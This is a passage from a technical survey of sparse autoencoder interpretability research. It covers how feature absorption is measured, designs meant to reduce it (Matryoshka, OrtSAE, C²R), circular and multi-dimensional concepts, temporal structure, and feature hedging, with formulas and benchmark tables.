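To estimate how common such cases are, *A is for Absorption* defines an absorption rate. For each letter, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with the same probe test that detects feature splitting, keeping each extra latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03. Separate latents for "L" and "l" would both count.
2. Collect the tokens that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200 and use it to estimate the total.
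3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating them one by one.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of the letter's tokens that the probe identifies}}$$

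Suppose the probe identifies 1,000 words that start with S and the main latents miss 100 of them. If 60 of those 100 have a dominant absorbing latent, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 40 misses don't count toward that rate.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and judged that the exact values mattered little. For example, they thought any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 in the last step would work about as well. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the threshold for that measure.

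The rate is probably too low. If two latents both absorb a concept, neither may have a large enough lead over the other to be counted. Partial absorption is also missed, because the main latent still fires weakly.

The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's token has little effect, even if the latent has absorbed the letter.

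SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, avoids this problem by dropping the ablation. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it directly measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. If $q$ is that direction, latent $i$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot q)}{x\cdot q}$$

This works at any layer and can detect partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two such measures. The first counts full absorption, where the main latents are essentially at zero and another latent supplies at least 40% of the projection. The second is fractional and also counts what other latents contribute when the main latents supply too little. Absorption rates from the 2024 paper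 therefore can't be compared directly with those from later benchmarks.

### Wider and sparser SAEs

The absorption rate in Gemma Scope rose with SAE width and fell as L0 increased. Both trends fit the explanation above. A wider SAE has more room for latents as specific as "short", and a tighter sparsity limit increases the benefit of replacing two active latents with one. The rate showed no obvious pattern by layer but varied a lot between letters.

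Adjusting an SAE's width or L0 doesn't solve absorption, because a higher L0 also tends to make first-letter latents less precise, and a narrower SAE leaves out more of the specific concepts. The researchers examined hundreds of SAEs and found no combination of the two settings that eliminated absorption.

They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. L1 SAEs showed absorption on both models, and TopK SAEs showed it on Llama. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses, though they trained only a few extra SAEs.

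Absorption also occurs outside spelling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. Someone reading the larger SAE might wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

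The term "absorption" has also acquired a second, nearly opposite meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where children such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their separate latents and share a single "fruit" direction. Suppose $k$ children are present at once, and ignoring each child's distinctive part adds $\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$, and a lone parent latent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent is therefore cheaper when

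$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If only one child is present, using the parent latent alone is never better than using the child latent alone, since it takes just as many latents and reconstructs the activation less well. The formula therefore doesn't predict cases like "short", where the specific latent fires and the general one doesn't. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the switch to a parent direction happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

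### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the original toy model, absorption requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder to differ. The encoder direction is $p - c$, so the latent doesn't fire when the child is active, but the decoder direction is $p$. A tied SAE uses the same direction for both and can't form this pair. In the four-feature experiment, tying the weights restored all four true features.

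*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post by members of the same team, reports that the result didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where tied SAEs still had similar problems. The post investigates why, using toy data in which the number of latents no longer matches the number of true features.

Spare latents did no harm in tied SAEs. With four independent true features and eight latents, the tied SAE learned all four features and left the other four latents unused. The untied SAE learned a duplicate latent and a composite latent for two unrelated features. The tied SAE also learned the true features when the researchers made some of them children of another, as long as it had spare latents.

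SAEs with too few latents had more problems. The researchers created 20 true features with different frequencies and strengths and gave each SAE only five latents. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs recovered the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error, features 4 to 8. Then they made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7. Feature 12 wasn't important enough to get its own latent, so the tied SAE mixed some of it into the latents for 5 and 7. The latent for 5 also gained a negative component of 7, and the latent for 7 a negative component of 5, probably because this kept the SAE from writing too much of feature 12 when both fired.

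A language model's SAE presumably lacks latents for many of the model's concepts, so this case may be more realistic than the one where tying works. The latents in this experiment also fired weakly whenever feature 12 appeared without their main feature, which produced extra peaks in their activation histograms.

The researchers tried to use these peaks to repair the latents by penalizing activations below 70% of each latent's recent maximum. The SAE then recovered its five features cleanly. But when they made feature 6 the parent, the repaired SAE had no latent for it, even though it was the most important feature for reconstruction. They also struggled to make the method work on language models, probably because the peaks there overlap and it isn't clear that the highest one belongs to the concept of interest.

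### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues took a different approach and changed what the general latents have to do. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them at several points. In their main experiment the divisions came after 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At each division, the latents up to that point have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors:

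$$\sum_{m \in M} \left\| x - \Big(b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \right\|^2$$

where $M$ is the list of division points. Early latents count towards all five reconstructions, so they do best by representing concepts that are useful across many inputs. Later latents can add detail.

This discourages absorption. For example, suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents, "short" comes later, and the activation is again $p + c$. If the parent latent fires, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, for an error of 1. If "short" has absorbed the parent and the parent latent doesn't fire, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, for an error of 2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by at most 0.2, which is less than the added error, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

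The protection works only if a division falls between the two latents. If "starts with S" and "short" are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the original incentive returns.

The Matryoshka design worked well on Bussmann and colleagues' toy data, a tree of 20 true features in which each child feature appeared only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents stopped firing when their child latents fired, but in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size they stayed on. On the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a female-names latent that still fired on both names.

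They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew, its scores on most tests held steady or improved, while those of other designs often got worse.

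The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% compared with 72%), and training took about 50% longer. Some loss of reconstruction quality is expected, because absorption helps an ordinary SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues took the results as evidence that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and isn't a fundamental limit of SAEs.

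*Broken Latents* casts doubt on the design's assumption that a small dictionary will learn clean parents if it has no room for their children. The researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on data with one parent, two children and an unrelated feature. The parent appeared in 30% of inputs, and each child appeared in 40% of those. The latent learned the parent with some of each child mixed in, and tying the weights made almost no difference.

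A short calculation shows why. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. If it writes only $p$, it misses each child 40% of the time, for an average error of 0.8 from the two children. If it writes $p + 0.4c_1 + 0.4c_2$, the average of the inputs it fires on, the error falls to 0.48. Training pushes the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE the same way. The parent latent is then contaminated by its children instead of having a hole. This is a form of feature hedging, which the later balanced Matryoshka SAE tries to reduce.

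The absorption test would miss this contamination, because it detects main latents that fail to fire. First letters may also be an easy case, since the post suggests that the mixing should be milder when the parent usually appears without any particular child, and no single word makes up a large share of the words starting with S. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is therefore good evidence that Matryoshka training makes main latents skip fewer cases, but weaker evidence that the latents are faithful in other respects.

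### Penalising overlap between latents

An absorbing latent's direction overlaps with its parent's, as a composite latent's does with those of its parts. In the toy model, $p$ and $p + c$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71, whereas $p$ and $c$ have a similarity of zero. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises this overlap during training. For each latent, it finds the most similar other decoder direction, squares the cosine similarity, and adds the average of these squares to the loss. Till had proposed something close to this for composite latents a year earlier. To save time, OrtSAE searches for the closest match within random groups of 8,192 latents, redrawn at every step.

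On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption rate was 65% lower than that of a comparable BatchTopK SAE. The rate was still somewhat higher than a Matryoshka SAE's, but OrtSAE explained about two percentage points more of the variance and added little training time.

The penalty may leave many absorbing latents in place because their overlap with the parent is small. Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.71 in the toy model, because most of its direction represents other things about "short". The penalty could also push apart concepts whose directions actually overlap in the model.

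Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, uses activations as well as directions. It also pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, but it penalises the pair's activity across a batch of inputs. For each latent, it squares the activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root. It then adds the two results and weights the total by the latents' squared cosine similarity.

The toy model's frequencies show how this reverses the incentive. In a batch of 100 inputs, the parent appears alone in 20 and with the child in 5. Keeping decoder directions at length 1, the two penalties, before C²R's similarity weighting, are:

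| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $25 + 5 = 30$ | $20 + 5\sqrt2 \approx 27.1$ |
| C²R | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ |

L1 favours absorption, and C²R penalises it. But C²R doesn't push absorption all the way to zero. In this example its penalty is lowest, at about 7.07, when the child's latent has taken over a third of the parent's strength. In general, the low point is at

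$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the parent's summed squared strength on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the child's own summed squared strength. Jin and colleagues measured a median $A/B$ of about 82 in their Gemma SAEs, which puts the low point at about a tenth. They found that 88% of absorbing pairs were above their own low point, where the penalty works in the right direction.

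They compared the main designs on three models, each with 65,536 latents on Gemma and an L0 of 100 throughout. The absorption rates were:

| Design | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Qwen3-8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.109 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

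The figures for layer 12 of Gemma are averages over five training runs, and the confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap. In the reported results, Matryoshka has less absorption than C²R everywhere except on Qwen, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best of the four on absorption in that comparison. Their argument that C²R has the lowest absorption among the designs that don't reduce reconstruction quality is better supported, though Matryoshka reduces it only slightly.

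The Qwen results are harder to explain, because even the ordinary BatchTopK SAE had an absorption rate below 1%, about a twentieth of its rate on Llama. First letters may be easier to separate in Qwen's activations at that layer, or the test may work less well there. Either way, a low rate on one model is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

Most of these comparisons also rely on the first-letter task, as does *Tree SAE* (2026), another design for hierarchical concepts. Korznikov et al. and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extend the test to families of related concepts, which are closer to what someone would want to monitor.

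Jin and colleagues also found that a lower absorption rate can come with a worse dictionary. When they applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, the rate fell from 0.059 to 0.026, below Matryoshka's average. But the dictionary became much more redundant, as the average similarity between each latent and its closest match rose from 0.10 to 0.57. The reconstructions also did more damage to the model's predictions.

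## Concepts that do not fit a single direction, 2024 to 2026

Absorption and composite latents distort concepts that have their own direction, but some concepts don't seem to have one. The days of the week repeat, so they can't be arranged along a straight line with every day next to both of its neighbours. They can be arranged in a circle, but a circle needs two dimensions, and each latent writes only one direction. An SAE can still reconstruct such a concept with several latents that each represent part of it.

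### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a concept irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, so a model's representation of location could count as two simpler concepts. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position, and most points have nonzero values for both.

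The researchers expected an SAE to spread many latents over such a plane, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. So they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group showed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups showed the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and couldn't tell whether such concepts are rare or their method missed them.

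To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly despite having the circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For Mistral and Llama 3 8B, they then edited the activation at the day's token, moving its position on the circle to another day and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this pushed the model's output towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. The plane they had found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task, so the group of latents had recovered something the model uses.

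Two later studies narrow this conclusion. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal sum from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model usually output the predicted number and never a month. One circle represents the starting month, and another appears once the model has its answer, but the calculation in between uses neither.

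*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the positions between days carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

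They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, one latent per weekday would represent each day correctly and lose only the order of the days. The loss would be more serious for a continuous concept such as colour, which they leave for future work.

### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents. It can rebuild any point exactly from the two nearest decoder directions. Averaged around the circle, the sum of the two activations is

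$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which gives:

| Latents | Each latent fires for | Average L1 term |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 1.27 |
| 8 | 6 hours | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 hours | 1.01 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, but the L1 penalty falls as the arcs get shorter. The penalty can't go below 1, because the point is at distance 1 from the centre, so most of the decrease comes while the arcs are still long. A limit on the number of active latents also favours short arcs. With 24 latents, the nearest one alone reconstructs any point with a squared error of at most 0.02, compared with at most 0.5 for 4 latents.

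Researchers call this tiling. One of the 24 latents might fire only between 2 and 4 p.m., and someone reading its examples would reasonably name it "mid-afternoon". That name would fit every example, but nothing about the latent would show that 23 others belong with it, or that 11 p.m. is close to 1 a.m. The boundaries between the latents are also arbitrary, unlike the boundary between letters and digits when a base64 feature splits. Rotating all 24 latents by half an hour would give an equally good SAE with different apparent concepts.

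Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle and saw this happen with 4, 8 and 24 latents. (A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) The loss fell by less than the table suggests, partly because a ReLU encoder can't produce exactly the right activations, but it kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

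### What tiling costs rarer concepts

Extra latents on the circle aren't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues model SAE training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each concept, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the concept's frequency and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with that many latents. An ordinary one-directional concept needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. A wider SAE would then simply pick up rarer concepts. A circle can go on using new latents, so it competes with them.

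With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 8 to 24 latents in the table lowers the loss by about 0.0003 per extra latent each time the circle is active. A first latent for a missing concept lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time that concept appears. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by continuing to tile the circle if the circle is active more than about 3,000 times as often as the missing concept. That ratio is plausible if the circle represents the time of day and the missing concept is a specialised technical term.

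Michaud and colleagues assume that concept frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents representing it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common manifolds take up so many latents that the ratio of concepts found to latents approaches zero as an SAE gets wider. In one simulation, a single very common manifold caused an SAE with 100 million latents to represent only 3 million concepts.

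Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it is that real activations vary in strength as well as position. Engels and colleagues' weekday circle, for instance, looks more like a cone. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength of their synthetic data vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to fire only on a short arc, and the same threshold gives a wider or narrower arc when the strength changes.

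Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in nearly the same direction, but there was little sign of this in Gemma Scope. Some of its SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, but in the one examined, the duplicates never fired. This makes a runaway loss of rare concepts less likely, although it doesn't rule out tiling by a few dozen latents.

### The shape each SAE assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, make a more general argument. A latent can match a concept only if the encoder can draw a boundary around that concept, and each type of encoder draws boundaries of a particular shape:

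- A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others.
- A TopK latent fires when its score is among the $k$ highest, so its region is roughly a wedge spreading out from the centre. Concepts have to differ in angle. Because $k$ is fixed, they also have to need the same number of latents.

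BatchTopK, which they didn't test, relaxes the requirement of equal numbers through its batch-wide budget.

One experiment used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not one closer to the centre. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both.

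Another experiment used five clusters that each spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions. A $k$ large enough for the cluster with the most dimensions would be far too large for the one with the fewest.

Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a reference point in activation space and measures the input's distance from it. It then turns the distances into non-negative activations that sum to 1, most of them exactly zero. The number of active latents can vary, and each latent can cover a small region anywhere in the space. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first experiment. Hindupur and colleagues also tested it on a small model of artificial grammar and on an image model. Its best latents matched parts of speech and image classes more closely than those of the other SAEs.

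They don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and the experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a language model's activation usually contains many concepts at once. SpaDE can also divide a concept too finely. It helps with concepts that other encoders can't isolate, but it would still divide a circle among several latents, each representing only one part.

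### Concepts that persist through a text

A concept can also persist across many tokens, as the topic of a conversation or the setting of a story usually does. But an SAE encodes each token separately, and its loss has no term linking one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the latents on successive tokens are independent.

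Language-model activations at different tokens are far from independent. In the two models measured, the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Activations also became more complex later in a text, as if they contained more concepts, while the SAE's sparsity budget stayed the same.

To see what SAEs capture, the researchers separated Gemma-2-2B's activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and measured how similar the SAE's latents were to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all scored 0.54 with the fast part but only 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part. In stories, the latents grouped tokens by word, so occurrences of "and" from different events ended up together. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the latents grouped the words according to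 the misleading first reading.

Someone looking for a latent that stays on throughout a discussion of medicine might therefore find latents for individual medical words instead. But the SAE loss doesn't penalise persistence either. If the activation carries the topic at every token, a latent can detect it every time. Lubana and colleagues mostly compared whole sets of latents. Their comparisons show a bias towards fast-changing information but don't show that persistent latents are absent.

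Their proposed method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to earlier tokens to predict part of the current activation, and an ordinary sparse encoder for the remainder. The predicted part scored 0.75 when compared with the slow-changing signal, and its groupings followed events in stories. The method explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE. Only the remainder has a sparsity penalty, and they showed latents with readable labels only there, so the method finds slow-changing structure but does not yet break it into named concepts.

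*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead sets aside some latents for high-level information and trains them to have similar activations on nearby tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises both methods for fixing in advance which part of the dictionary should persist, and tries to learn a separate timescale for each latent.

### Recovering a shape from a group of latents

If several latents together represent a circle, the circle may still be recoverable from the group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three ways a group of latents can capture such a shape. In compact capture, the same few latents act as coordinates and fire all over the shape. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, with little overlap. Dilution lies in between, with many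 partly redundant latents covering overlapping regions of different sizes.

Five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed dilution, meaning that reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of a curve and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

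Both labels are accurate, but they are easy to misread. Text may still be about temperature when the cold-weather latent is inactive. A stronger activation means the temperature is closer to the range that activates the latent most, not necessarily that temperature is more important in the text. Bhalla and colleagues add that steering with one latent can push the model's activations off the curve, which may explain why such steering is often unreliable.

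To find the groups, they estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Exclusion matters because latents on distant parts of a curve rarely fire together. This method clearly separated the latents for days, colours and temperature, whereas comparing decoder directions for similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. They also found a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

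Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, since some latents respond to several concepts and blur the groups. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, many of them also at Goodfire, change the SAE itself in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Their block-sparse featurizers replace single latents with small blocks of directions that switch on together. One block can then represent a whole circle, and the activations inside the block give the position on the circle. On synthetic shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

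Comparing blocks with single latents favours blocks, because a single latent can't trace out a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made the comparison fairer by also grouping the SAE's latents after training. On synthetic data in which concepts occurred independently, blocks recovered 77% of the variance, and the better of two grouping methods recovered 65%. When concepts tended to occur together, blocks still recovered 77%, but the grouping methods fell to 59% and 41% because they wrongly grouped related concepts as parts of one shape.

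Some shapes still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers on two image models, most concepts were spread over several blocks, and they had to ablate quite a few at once to see an effect.

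## Latents that mix correlated concepts, 2025 to 2026

A concept can have its own direction in the model and still be mixed with other concepts in the SAE, as when a latent for US cities writes partly in the direction of sports teams. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced such mixtures to SAEs with too few latents. If no latent represents sports teams, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by having latents for related concepts write a little of that direction. They named this feature hedging. Two of them later showed that the same mixing occurs when an SAE has enough latents but too few can be active at once.

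### One latent for two concepts

The simplest case has a parent and a child with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, and an SAE with a single latent. A share $p$ of inputs contain only the parent, and a share $q$ contain both. The SAE is tied and has no biases, so one direction $\ell$ of length 1 serves as both encoder and decoder, and the reconstruction is $(\ell\cdot x)\,\ell$. Suppose $\ell$ tilts away from the parent and towards the child by an angle $\theta$:

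$$\ell = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The squared error on an input $x$ is $\|x\|^2 - (\ell\cdot x)^2$. This equals $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent appears alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both appear, so the expected error is

$$E(\theta) = p\,\sin^2\theta + q\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p}$$

The best latent therefore matches the parent exactly only if the child never appears. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, the best tilt is about 17 degrees, and the expected error falls from 0.100 to 0.070. If the child usually accompanies the parent, with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, the best tilt is about 40 degrees. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found that adding an L1 penalty did not visibly change the best direction.

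Because the error is squared, a small tilt adds only about $\theta^2$ when the parent appears alone but removes about $2\theta$ when the parent and child appear together. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rare the child is.

A rare child feature tilts the parent latent only slightly. If Detroit makes up 2% of mentions of US cities, a lone US cities latent tilts towards Detroit by about 1 degree. It also tilts towards every other city that lacks its own latent. If 50 equally common cities made up all the mentions, the best direction would be the "US city" direction plus one fiftieth of each city's direction, for a total tilt of about 8 degrees.

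An earlier post, also titled *Feature Hedging*, tried to remove this incentive by changing the loss. With the unsquared error, the best tilt in the case above is exactly zero as long as $q$ is below about $0.71p$. But the unsquared error can also have a second, local minimum at the halfway mixture, where training might get stuck, so the researchers started with the squared error and switched to the unsquared error partway through. They called this method snap loss.

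Snap loss recovered the true features in the simplest synthetic tests. It stopped working in a larger test when the researchers raised the frequency of the correlated features from 10% to 15%, and it failed for a parent feature that never appeared without at least one of its 14 child features. On Gemma-2-2B, they couldn't distinguish SAEs trained with snap loss from ordinary ones. They concluded that hedging in real models is either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak for their tests to detect.

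### What goes into the mixture

Hedging doesn't require a parent feature and a child feature. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. $f_1$ was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often $f_2$ appeared with and without $f_1$.

These SAEs had a decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction and so acts like a latent that is always on. When the two features were independent and $f_2$ appeared in 20% of inputs, the latent learned $f_1$ exactly, and the bias learned $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, its average across all inputs.

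A short calculation explains what happens in the other cases. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present. The bias does best by writing the average strength of $f_2$ on inputs without $f_1$. The latent then does best by writing the difference between that average and the one on inputs with $f_1$:

| Relationship | Frequency of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Frequency of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | Amount of $f_2$ in the latent | Can a higher L1 penalty remove it? |
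|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Nothing to remove |
| $f_2$ is a child of $f_1$ | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Sometimes |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | No |

The trained SAEs showed mixtures with these signs. In the parent-child case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, slightly more than the 0.2 in the table and close to the 0.24 from the tilt formula.

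The L1 penalty discourages latents from mixing positively correlated features, because a latent that contains some of $f_2$ also fires weakly on inputs with only $f_2$, which increases the penalty. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixture. The penalty doesn't help in this way with a child feature, which never appears without its parent, or with an anti-correlated feature, because a negative component can't make the latent fire more often.

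With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly, even at the lower penalty. This confirms that the lack of a second latent caused the mixing.

Hedging between anti-correlated concepts may matter most for language models, because most pairs of specific concepts rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry could include small negative components of many unrelated concepts, such as Harry Potter. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language-model SAEs, since even very wide ones miss concepts and almost every concept correlates with some others.

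### How hedging differs from absorption

A parent and child can produce either hedging or absorption, depending on whether the child has its own latent:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both concepts have one | One concept has none |
| Relationship between concepts | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | More absorption | Less hedging |
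| Parent latent's encoder | Gains a negative amount of the child | Gains a positive amount of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Stays correct | Gains a positive amount of the child |

If Detroit has its own latent, absorption can stop the US cities latent from firing on Detroit. If it doesn't, hedging makes the US cities latent fire slightly more strongly on Detroit and add a small Detroit component to the reconstructions of Chicago and Phoenix. The hedged latent could still have perfect precision and recall, so a test that only checks when it fires would not detect the distortion.

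Choosing an SAE's width is difficult because a narrower SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging by leaving more concepts without latents.

### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's latents, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents to the SAE. If an existing latent includes part of a concept that has no latent of its own, giving that concept a latent should remove that part from the existing one. To distinguish hedging from absorption, which should mainly change the existing latent's encoder, they measured changes in its decoder.

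They trained an SAE with $L$ latents and made a copy with 64 extra ones. They then trained both versions on the same additional text and compared the decoder directions of the original latents. If $\delta_i$ is the difference for latent $i$, the hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the space spanned by the new latents' directions. $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random directions, to correct for chance overlap. A value above zero indicates hedging.

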